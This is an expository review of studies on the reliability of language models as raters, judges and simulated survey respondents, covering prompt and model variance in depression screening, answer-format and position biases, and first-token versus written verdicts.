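The six ratings have a variance of 1.67. The email averages have a variance of 0.67 and the model averages have a variance of 1, so the emails account for 40% of the total and the models for 60%. If model B had instead rated the emails 5, 4 and 3, every email would have averaged 3. The emails would then account for none of the variance, and the 40% would come from an interaction, meaning that the gap between the models depends on the email.

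Lin did this for the 330 raters that added up expected values for the eight symptoms. More choices mean more interactions, and the estimates also allow for the limited number of models and participants, but the idea is the same:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Interaction of model and answer format | 15.8% |
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Interaction of participant and model | 8.1% |
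| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The choice of model explained nearly three times as much of the variance as stable differences between participants. The participants' share is only 31% even when it includes every interaction that involves them. These shares depend on which models are in the study, and Lin's included a one-billion-parameter model that typically flagged 99% of participants. The model share was still at least 1.9 times the participant share when each developer's models were left out in turn.

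Newer commercial models also differ a great deal. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies identical prompts about 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. Averaged over 13 measures, 34% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from general differences between models, and 32% from models responding differently to particular calls. The share from agreed differences between calls was 74% for sentiment but only 13% for integrity.

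Agreement was lowest, at 4%, for a measure that required the models to count specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text. A precise definition evidently doesn't guarantee agreement, but counting through thousands of words without tools is hard for a language model, so this result may have more to do with arithmetic than with judgement. Boustanifar and Mansouri chose cheap models available in November 2025. Disagreement was smaller with newer frontier models, but still substantial.

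### Good ranking, bad threshold

Two of Lin's models show how raters can be equally accurate by one measure and make very different decisions. These are the results for a typical configuration of each, per 100 people like those in the study, of whom 30 would have a positive screen:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens found | 16 | 29 |
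| False alarms | 8 | 51 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 48 |

A constant error leaves AUC unchanged but can push many people over the threshold of 10. Across all 880 raters, a rater's average overestimate of the PHQ-8 score explained 91% of the variance in how many people it flagged. Some of this relationship is built in, because both figures come from the same scores. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of average overestimate meant about 13 more people flagged per 100.

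If one rater flags 24 people and another flags 80 of the same 100, they must disagree about at least 56. More generally, if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares that two raters flag, their disagreement is

$$|p_A - p_B| + 2\min(\text{share only A flags},\ \text{share only B flags})$$

The first term is the disagreement that the unequal totals make unavoidable. It accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement among raters with a good AUC. The lenient raters flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus others.

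The raters differ in strictness and also in which participants they rate as most depressed. Lin tested this by having each rater select its highest-scoring participants, up to the number of positive screens. Two expected-value raters with a good AUC still made different decisions about 18% of participants. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments would offer about three in ten of them to different people if it switched from one rater to the other.

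### Which parts of the request matter

Lin also compared pairs of raters that differed in only one choice. The figures are the median share of participants who got a different decision:

| Change | At the threshold of 10 | Selecting equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall rating instead of eight | 24% | 15% |
| Counting unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
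| Reversing the answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Psychiatrist persona | 7% | 8% |

Telling a model to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent should change its ratings, because it changes what the model has to judge. Reversing the letters, so that A means "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changes nothing about the interview or the symptoms, yet it moved the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85. A bias towards particular letters would explain this, though the experiment can't show how such a bias arises inside the model. Letters also made the ranking worse, with a median AUC of 0.71, or 0.66 when reversed, compared with 0.78 for digits.

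The psychiatrist persona had a much smaller effect than the order of four letters. Changes outside the prompt can also matter more than the persona. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B from a compressed file with different software, a median of 21% of decisions changed.

The choice of numerical scale also affects scores. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on news sentences, film reviews and online comments. They kept the rest of the prompt fixed and used 16 scales, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5, whole numbers from −2 to +2, and any number from 0 to 10. They converted every score to a range of 0 to 1. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts in a different third of the range.

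Rounding explains some of this, because a model that can answer only 1, 2 or 3 has to push an in-between text up or down. But it can't explain all of it, since on a 21-point scale, rounding to the nearest whole number moves a score by at most 0.025, and switching between whole numbers and decimals moved scores by 0.078. Random variation may also contribute, because the models sampled their answers. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark with two equivalent wordings for each of 880 items, notes that a judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt, so raw disagreement between wordings overstates the effect of the wording.

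Toxicity ratings were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews rated for sentiment. On a scale from −5 to +5, the models apparently used 0 to mean "not toxic", but the conversion treats 0 as halfway to extremely toxic. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment that found a similar problem in people, who used the lower half of a scale less often when its ends were −5 and +5 instead of 0 and 10. Detailed rubrics made almost no difference, which suggests that the models' trouble came more from turning a judgement into a number than from unclear criteria.

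### How much a few human answers can fix

If a rater's main fault is a misplaced threshold, a clinic could move the threshold. Lin used the questionnaire answers of 40 participants to set each rater's threshold, so that the rater flagged roughly as many of them as had screened positive. On the remaining participants, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement between two raters fell from 40% to 20%.

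That is a large improvement for 40 questionnaires, but 75% accuracy is only slightly better than flagging nobody, which would have been correct for about 70% of participants because only 30% had a positive screen. The median rater also found 56% of the positive screens after recalibration, down from 83% before. A different rule, which kept at least 80% of the positive screens among the 40 participants, found 78% of those among the other participants, but accuracy was 68% and disagreement 27%.

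The raters still disagree because moving a threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them. Raters that rank people differently will keep flagging different people, however many questionnaires the clinic collects to set the threshold.

Lin then repeated the main analysis on 86 new interviews, with an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. Raters with a good AUC again disagreed about 40% of participants. The choice of model explained 26.2% of the variance, while differences between participants explained 13.0%. Reversing the letters changed the share flagged by 24 percentage points. Corrections from the original interviews did not always work on the new ones. Of the new participants, 34% had positive screens, but the median share flagged was 51%. Subtracting each rater's average error from the original interviews lowered it to 23%. Reusing the thresholds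 from those interviews worked better and gave 37%.

Both sets of interviews came from the same laboratory, and Lin added the recalibration analysis after seeing the results for the new interviews. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and couldn't reason before answering. Larger models ranked participants better but weren't better calibrated. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether psychiatrists would have disagreed less.

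### Why one kind of consistency predicts accuracy

Lin's raters scored high on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability. The median was 0.91, which means that the eight symptom ratings tended to rise and fall together. But across raters, alpha had almost no relationship with accuracy (its rank correlation with AUC was 0.02). Agreement across rewordings, measured by how well a rater's scores correlated with those of the same model under other wordings, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with AUC. In the new interviews, the correlations with AUC were −0.06 for alpha and 0.67 for agreement across rewordings.

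A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a participant's total score is $D + W$, where $D$ reflects depression and $W$ is an error that depends on how the wording interacts with that participant's transcript. Let $a$ be the share of the variance that comes from $D$, and assume that the errors under different wordings are unrelated. Then

$$\text{correlation between wordings} = a, \qquad \text{correlation with depression} = \sqrt{a}$$

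With $a = 0.9$, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.95. With $a = 0.3$, they are 0.30 and 0.55. Alpha can be high in both cases because all eight symptom ratings use the same wording and $W$ can raise them together. Rewording the request gives $W$ a new value, which exposes the error.

Rewording the request would still not reveal an error that a model makes under every wording. For example, talkative participants were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 totals predicted, and so were participants with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. If a model mistakes talkativeness for depression however the request is worded, its ratings will be wrong even though they agree with each other.

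Lin tested whether agreement could be used to choose a rater without any questionnaire answers. In the new interviews, each model's most consistent configuration beat that model's median in 9 of 11 cases, but beat a plain default (the questionnaire's wording, digits and expected values) in only 5. A rating that changes when the request is reworded is suspect, but stability isn't a good reason to prefer one sensible prompt over another.

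### Saying no to both questions

Someone who approves of a decision should answer Yes to "Do you approve?" and No to "Do you oppose?" Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested this consistency in a 2025 study of moral judgement. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they compared GPT-4o and three other models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models tended to answer No even when the question was rephrased so that Yes would express the same judgement. People did not show this bias. It appeared again in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, an abstract of the same research, describes the models' task as emulating people's decisions or advising on them, so the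 bias is directly relevant to simulation.

In a fourth experiment, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but neither the version without chatbot training nor CENTAUR, a version trained on psychology experiments, had it. Chatbot training may therefore have introduced the bias, although a comparison within one model family is weak evidence for a general rule.

The problem isn't limited to Yes/No questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

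A model that answers No to both the "approve" and "oppose" versions of a question might favour the word "no", the option in that position or the act of disagreeing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three possibilities with 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang measured bias from −1 (the model always says No) to +1 (it always says Yes), with 0 for a model whose answers to the two versions are consistent.

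Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when Yes was listed first, and its published components imply a score of about −0.49 when No was listed first. The average, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of its position. Some of the model's responses couldn't be decoded, so the exact values are uncertain, but the bias is too large to be due to chance.

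GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased on the Yes/No questions, at −0.08. When A and B replaced Yes and No, with the order of the answers balanced, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, so it leaned towards agreeing both that it approved and that it opposed. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this preference in the Yes/No questions, or the model may simply respond differently to letters. Either way, asking the Yes/No questions in both directions would not have revealed the preference. More reasoning reduced it to 0.22.

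These biases mattered most for dilemmas on which a model had no clear preference. Huang estimated each preference, $\theta$, from 24 versions of a numerical rating task, and modelled the chance of choosing a course of action as

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the bias, whose sign depends on how the question is asked, and $s$ is how gradually the answer changes as the preference changes. If $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$, the two versions of the question give probabilities of 95% and 5% at $\theta = 0$, but both give more than 99% at $\theta = 0.8$. The bias determines the answer to a finely balanced dilemma but has no visible effect on a clear one, so a researcher who tests a prompt only on obviously rude and obviously polite emails could miss it.

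The numerical ratings were fairly consistent. Estimates of a preference typically varied by about 0.14 between versions, on a scale from −1 to +1, which is much less than the largest Yes/No biases. This is some evidence that the models had stable preferences across formats, at least for well-known dilemmas and several ways of asking for a number.

### Edits that should change the verdict

Stability alone doesn't make a judge valid, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether verdicts change when the relevant property does. The question was whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. They edited claims to change the answer, for example by replacing "some" with "all" or deleting "may". Three people read the pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and an edit counted only if at least two of them agreed that it had changed the claim as intended.

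The researchers asked seven fairly cheap models for graded scores, then set each model's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of harmless edits and changed on only 31.9% of real ones:

| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
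| Turning one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses (harmless) | 8.4% |
| Changing the register (harmless) | 5.3% |
| Changing the format (harmless) | 2.9% |

All seven models were better at noticing when a claim had been changed to cover more cases than when it had been changed to sound more certain. A looser cut-off would have caught more of the real changes but also produced more false alarms, so the 31.9% figure depends partly on the cut-off. Rates ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models might do better still.

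Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured this side of validity in judges before. This is slightly too strong, because *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) had already paired edits that should reverse a verdict with edits that shouldn't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is not the MT-Bench paper with a similar title, reports a related test with less subtle changes. A model wrote one response to satisfy a rule and another to break it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each separately. Its verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction for 17.8% and stayed the same for the rest. A judge that answered at random would change its verdict equally often in each direction, so Qwen2.5-7B did better than chance, but not by much.

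### Pairs with nothing to choose between

The opposite test gives a judge two responses of equal quality and lets it call a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) began with exact duplicates. They call a preference between identical responses "dark current", and they found it was rare. Two Qwen models judged 102 duplicate pairs under each of two prompts and never picked a winner. In a repeat with two more models, one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner in 2 of 102 pairs under one prompt.

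In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 trials with duplicate text but picked a winner on all 80 trials in which both responses were empty or contained only spaces. Combining the results would give a false-preference rate of two thirds, even though every error occurred on blank responses.

The same experiment included 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements. Each judge saw every pair in both orders:

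| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position won twice | 58 | 32 | 5 |
| Same answer won twice | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| One win and one tie | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Two ties | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B almost never called a tie. Llama nearly always chose by position, which is clearly an error. Qwen2.5-14B often chose the same answer in both orders, which is not clearly an error because it might reflect either a bias towards some style of writing or a real difference in quality that the list of requirements missed.

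A stricter prompt can suppress false preferences, but it may suppress real ones too. With Qwen2.5-32B, it removed every false preference between the equal answers. When one answer met just one more requirement than the other, it also cut how often the model identified the better answer from 94% to 50%. On the 102 benchmark items, where each pair now had a better and a worse response, the stricter prompt raised the same model's ties from 1 to 67 out of 204 judgements. Wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, but correct ones fell from 168 to 120. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a wrong choice is worse than a tie.

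Models can avoid this trade-off. Usami and colleagues also wrote 96 small programming tasks and checked every permitted input by computer, so they knew which programs were equivalent and which were faulty. Three newer models called a tie on every equivalent pair in both orders. Under the more neutral prompt, Qwen3.8 chose the correct program over the faulty one in 96% of judgements, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time. These tasks were simple and had an exact criterion, whereas no comparable test can establish whether an email is polite.

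## Experiments that compare the one-word answer with a longer one

A model that answers "Yes" when asked whether an email is polite might answer "No" if it first wrote a paragraph about the email's tone. To test this, researchers give the same model the same item twice, once asking for a single word and once letting it write before it answers. A difference between the two answers doesn't by itself show which is better.

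### The first token and the finished verdict

Villuri and colleagues tested five small open-weight models as judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They asked each judge to compare pairs of responses from JudgeBench and LLMBar, in both orders, and to answer with exactly one character. They then compared the verdict forced from the first token with the verdict the same judge reached when it could keep writing. They called a pair compliant only if the judge would have begun with a permitted character in both orders.

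Compliance varied with the items, the labels and the prompt. Qwen3-8B complied on every LLMBar pair but on only 51% of JudgeBench pairs, many of which are technical questions suited to step-by-step work. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the JudgeBench figure to 68%. Llama-3.1-8B complied on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, but Cappelletti and colleagues had found that the same model gave a valid first token only 9.5% of the time with their multiple-choice prompt. Researchers therefore have to measure compliance with their own prompt and items.

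On 924 non-compliant pairs, swapping the positions of the two responses flipped the verdict to the other response 89.7% of the time under the forced read, compared with 47.5% after generation. With two options and no ties, a flip means that the judge picked the same position both times. Under the forced read, the judge picked the first position in 827 of the 829 flips.

Letting the judges write did not reveal a clear preference that the first token had hidden. The 47.5% flip rate is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss, and both readouts were near chance at finding the correct response. On these pairs, the forced read mostly replaced a guess with a consistent choice of whichever response came first.

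This also explains why accuracy hardly moved. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, but its flip rate is 100% instead of 50%. Across ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels, the readouts differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven combinations and by at most 6.7 points in the rest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the forced read misleads people who audit judges more than people who use them. This should reassure only users who show the judge both orders. If a company always listed its own chatbot's reply first, the chatbot would win nearly every non-compliant pair.

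Even when a judge's first token is a permitted answer, it can differ from the judge's written verdict. On a sample of such compliant pairs, the two disagreed 5.5% of the time for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and never for Llama-3.1-8B. In these cases, the output began with one answer and reached a different one after some reasoning. A high compliance rate doesn't rule this out, since Phi-3.5-mini complied on 97% of JudgeBench pairs.

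Generating text only when the judge would not have begun with a verdict cut the amount of generated text by 85.5%, but led to those occasional reversals. That seems a sensible compromise for anyone with access to the logits. However, the evidence about non-compliant pairs comes entirely from Qwen3, because the other two judges complied so often that there were no more than a handful of such pairs.

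### Larger mismatches in older models

Earlier chat models had a much worse version of this problem. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six open-weight models 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten different orders. They trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply, and it agreed with their own labels 99% of the time. The first-token answer differed from the written one in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

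Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer up to half of the questions. It also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of the MMLU exam. A researcher who read only the logits would still have recorded a moral judgement for each of those questions.

Stricter instructions generally reduced the mismatch between forced and written answers but didn't remove it, and giving an example often made it worse. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's forced answer was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

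In a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared accuracy on MMLU under the two readouts:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:". Reading the third token instead of the first, to skip this repetition, made its answers only slightly more stable, and they were still less stable than its written answers.

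Here the longer answer was clearly better, whereas in Villuri and colleagues' test it made little difference to accuracy. The most likely reason is that Gemma could often produce the correct answer to an exam question, but the forced one-word reading did not capture it. On the pairs where the small Qwen3 judges failed to comply, they had no good answer to capture.

### Eight ways to fill in a survey

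Surveys need a different test, because the aim is to match what people chose. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers using eight methods with each of ten open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models predicted how respondents voted in the US in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025, and how respondents to a 2021 US survey answered seven questions about social change.

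The researchers scored individual predictions with macro-averaged F1. For each answer option, F1 combines two shares: how many of the model's predictions of that option were right, and how many of the people who chose it the model found. Averaging over options gives a small party as much weight as a large one. The table shows the estimated change in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with reading ordinary first-token probabilities:

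| Method | What the model produces | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, restricted | One permitted token | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Answer prefix | A token after "My answer is" | −0.015 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Restricted choice | An option in a JSON field | 0.019 | 0.225 | 0.241 | 0.028 |
| Restricted reasoning | Reasoning, then an option, in JSON | 0.013 | 0.206 | 0.207 | 0.038 |
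| Verbalized distribution | A probability for every option | 0.005 | 0.276 | 0.252 | 0.009 |
| Open-ended classification | Free text, which the same model classifies | 0.025 | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.026 |
| Open-ended distribution | Free text, which the same model turns into probabilities | 0.012 | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.018 |

Ahnert and colleagues single out restricted choice for consistent improvement. It came second on all four datasets, but every other method did badly somewhere or needed far more computation. The evidence on written reasoning is mixed. Adding reasoning to restricted choice lowered the estimate on the three voting datasets and raised it on the attitude questions. In a combined analysis that left out set-ups with many invalid answers, restricted reasoning did best on individual predictions. Using the built-in reasoning of two Qwen3 models did not consistently improve their match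 to groups of people.

Restricted choice was also much less sensitive than first-token probabilities to how the prompt presented the options. The researchers listed the options forwards and backwards, in full and with letters, and measured agreement among the answers with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. For the largest models, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.76 with open-ended classification. For the smallest models, no method scored above 0.34.

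The best method for simulating individuals isn't necessarily the best for simulating a poll, because restricted choice records a single answer for each persona, while a verbalized distribution keeps the uncertainty. Ahnert and colleagues compared the simulated and real answers of demographic groups by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Compared with restricted choice, verbalized distributions lowered this distance by 4.8, 10.8 and 1.2 percentage points on the three voting datasets. On the attitude questions, where they used a different distance measure, verbalized distributions did slightly worse. The readout therefore accounts for some of the flattening in simulated polls, but changing it does not eliminate the flattening.

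### Why both results can hold

The bare first token did badly in both studies, but they appear to conflict over whether the model needs to write freely. Villuri and colleagues count constrained decoding as a kind of forced read, yet restricted choice, which uses constrained decoding, did well.

The studies differ partly in their standard of comparison. Villuri and colleagues mainly asked whether the forced one-word answer behaves like the model's own written verdict, while Ahnert and colleagues asked whether the model's answer matches a person's. A one-word answer can differ from what the model would have written and still predict people's answers better than the written verdict does.

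The tasks also differ in how much reasoning they require. Many JudgeBench pairs depend on a calculation or a piece of code that the judge has to work through. A persona that describes a conservative, strongly Republican voter leaves little to work out, and reasoning can't supply facts about the person that the prompt omits.

The two methods also differ in where the answer appears. In a bare forced read the verdict comes first, whereas in restricted choice it follows the "answer_option" label, which cues an answer. Restricting the first token gave no improvement over the ordinary first token, so banning all other tokens can't be what helps.

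The cue alone doesn't seem to be enough either. "My answer is" also signals that an answer comes next, but it barely helped here, although a similar prefix more than doubled Gemma's exam score in Cappelletti and colleagues' test. Restricted choice also differs because the model writes out the whole option, so its answer doesn't depend on a single token. That may matter more with the nine or ten options in the German surveys than with the three in the US vote, and the gains were far larger in Germany. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

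Villuri and colleagues tested neither a prefix nor a JSON field, so nobody knows whether an answer slot of either kind would have stopped their judges from favouring the first position. It probably wouldn't have made them much more accurate on the 924 pairs, where they scored near chance even when they wrote at length.

### Turning free text into a rating

A model simulating a respondent can also answer in words, which a separate step then converts to a number. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, using 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as consumers with matching demographic details.

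The researchers compared three methods. The model could give a digit directly. It could write a short statement, which a second copy of the model, prompted as a rating expert, turned into a digit. Or software could compare the statement with five reference statements, one for each rating. For this it used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measured how closely two lists point in the same direction. If $s_r$ is the similarity to the reference statement for rating $r$, that rating gets the probability

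$$p_r = \frac{s_r}{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5}$$

With similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, and the expected rating 3.45.

| Method | Product ranking, GPT-4o | Product ranking, Gemini | Distribution, GPT-4o | Distribution, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct digit | 80% | 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Text, then a second prompt | 85% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
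| Text, then similarity | 90% | about 90% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The ranking figures give the correlation between simulated and real product averages as a percentage of the correlation between two halves of the human sample, so 100% would be as good as asking more people. The distribution figures are 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and human ratings. For example, if 10% of people and 50% of simulated consumers chose 3 or less, and the gap was smaller at every other rating, the score would be 0.6.

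Letting the models answer in free text instead of with a digit improved the ranking a little and the distribution of ratings a great deal. When asked for a digit, the models nearly always chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. A prompt that encouraged higher ratings brought the models' distribution slightly closer to the human one but made the ranking worse.

Maier and colleagues argue that the narrow distributions come from asking for a digit and aren't a basic limit of the models. The ranking results give this some support. The distribution results are less convincing, because the similarity method gives some probability to several ratings even when the statement is definite. At least part of the realistic spread therefore comes from converting statements into ratings.

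In a further experiment, the researchers left out all demographic details. Gemini's distribution score rose to 0.91, the best in the study, but its ranking score fell to 50%. The simulated consumers liked almost everything, as real ones did, but distinguished poorly between products. A company that compared versions of the method only by distribution score would have picked the one least useful for choosing a product. The researchers work for PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, both of which could gain from cheaper market research, so an independent test on other products would be valuable.

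### Judges that reason before the verdict

In much current practice, a judge model reasons in writing before giving a one-word judgement, so it computes that judgement from its own reasoning as well as the original prompt.

Asking a judge model to reason before it answers can remove useful information about its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of expected values with most likely answers came up earlier, ran each of their four judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. When GPT-4o scored single responses on a nine-point scale, the explanation cut the standard deviation of the model's probability distribution over scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3. When they used expected values for scoring, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, explanations usually helped when judges chose directly between two responses,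 and one small judge's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75% to 33% without them.

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its verdict token can show almost no uncertainty. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied models that check a claim against evidence and can answer that the evidence supports it, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. When gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict, the verdict token had a median probability of 1.000 across 279 responses, and never below 0.99998. The model has already reached its verdict in the reasoning, and the token only repeats it, so an expected-value score computed from that token's probabilities is effectively the same as the written answer. To get graded scores from such a judge, a researcher would have to sample several complete answers and average them.

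Whether reasoning improves accuracy seems to depend on how much the judge has to work out. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models mark other models' solutions as correct or incorrect, given the right answer. Of the 13 judges they could test both ways, 8 were more accurate on mathematics with one-word verdicts, and 8 were more accurate on general questions with reasoning. Both results are close to an even split, but some individual gains were large. For example, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

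When the judge is given the right answer, marking mathematics mostly means comparing two numbers, so extra reasoning might not help. But the experiment's design may make reasoning look less useful than it is. The one-word prompt limited the judge to checking the final answer, and the marking key was also based only on the final answer. A judge that reasoned through the whole solution could be marked wrong for rejecting bad working that happened to end in the right number.

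*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reaches the opposite overall conclusion for small judges. It compared three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with their built-in reasoning on and off. Reasoning made them more accurate, and in a test of bias towards long responses it raised the judge's consistency from 74% to 83%. These models had learned in training to reason before answering. That may explain some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, whose judges had no such training and were prompted for a brief explanation.

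The content of a judge's written reasoning may matter more than its length. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions and counted contradictions. Deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement. Having the judge write its own scoring criteria for the question cut contradictions between its verdicts on the two orders of a pair by 16.1%. They suspect that judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs, and that written criteria keep the standard fixed.

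Reasoning has brought only small benefits for simulated survey respondents. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), switching it on changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points for any model and made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower. The spread of answers became more realistic for some models, and one model's best correlation with real respondents rose from 0.504 to 0.590. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also found similar accuracy with and without reasoning, but there the reasoned answers clustered heavily on a few options. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that Pew's simulated respondents matched real ones about equally well at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

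### Why a longer answer need not be closer to the judgement

Writing a paragraph can create a judgement as well as report one, because what the model has already written affects what it writes next. If its reply to the email question begins by calling the message "curt", a final No becomes more likely. On another run, the reply might have begun with "professional" and ended with Yes. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of doubt to the model committing to one of several lines of reasoning it could have followed. The paragraph therefore doesn't necessarily reflect the model's real view better than the single word does.

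If longer answers expressed a single underlying judgement, answers of different lengths should agree. Nair and Wang (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They inferred which values each model favoured from its choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They then asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, most important first, and inferred the values again from the order of the arguments. The short and long answers agreed only weakly. Long answers of different lengths also agreed only weakly, although those with 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those with 5.

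The gap between short and long answers is partly due to how they were measured, since a choice between two actions and the order of a list are different kinds of evidence. This explanation doesn't apply to the comparison among lists, because they all went through the same procedure.

A paragraph also has to be converted to a rating before it can be compared with a digit, and the conversion adds errors of its own. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models about government actions that restrict rights, such as emergency measures after a disaster. The models answered with either a digit from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. The two ratings matched well for some models and badly for others, including Llama 3.3 70B. On 20 scenarios that four people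 also rated, no model's digits differed significantly from the human ratings, but the paragraph ratings of nine of the eleven models did, mostly showing stronger endorsement of the restrictions.

With four people and 20 scenarios, this sample could detect only large differences, so it can't establish that the digits are right. It does give a reason not to assume that the paragraphs are right. GPT-4.1 is itself a simulated rater here, and the task was hard even for people. Two human readers gave a paragraph the same rating only 56% of the time, though their ratings were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

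A one-word limit does not always change the answer. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models, including recent frontier ones, to name things such as a tree or a flower. Oak made up 94% of the one-word answers and came first in 95% of the free replies. The limit mattered more for comparisons between models. The rank correlation between how unusual a model's answers were with and without the limit was 0.58. Some common answers also changed, with Picasso the most common painter in one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh in free replies. These questions have no right answer and involve no rating, but the results suggest that a word limit can leave the overall pattern of answers intact while changing which models stand out.

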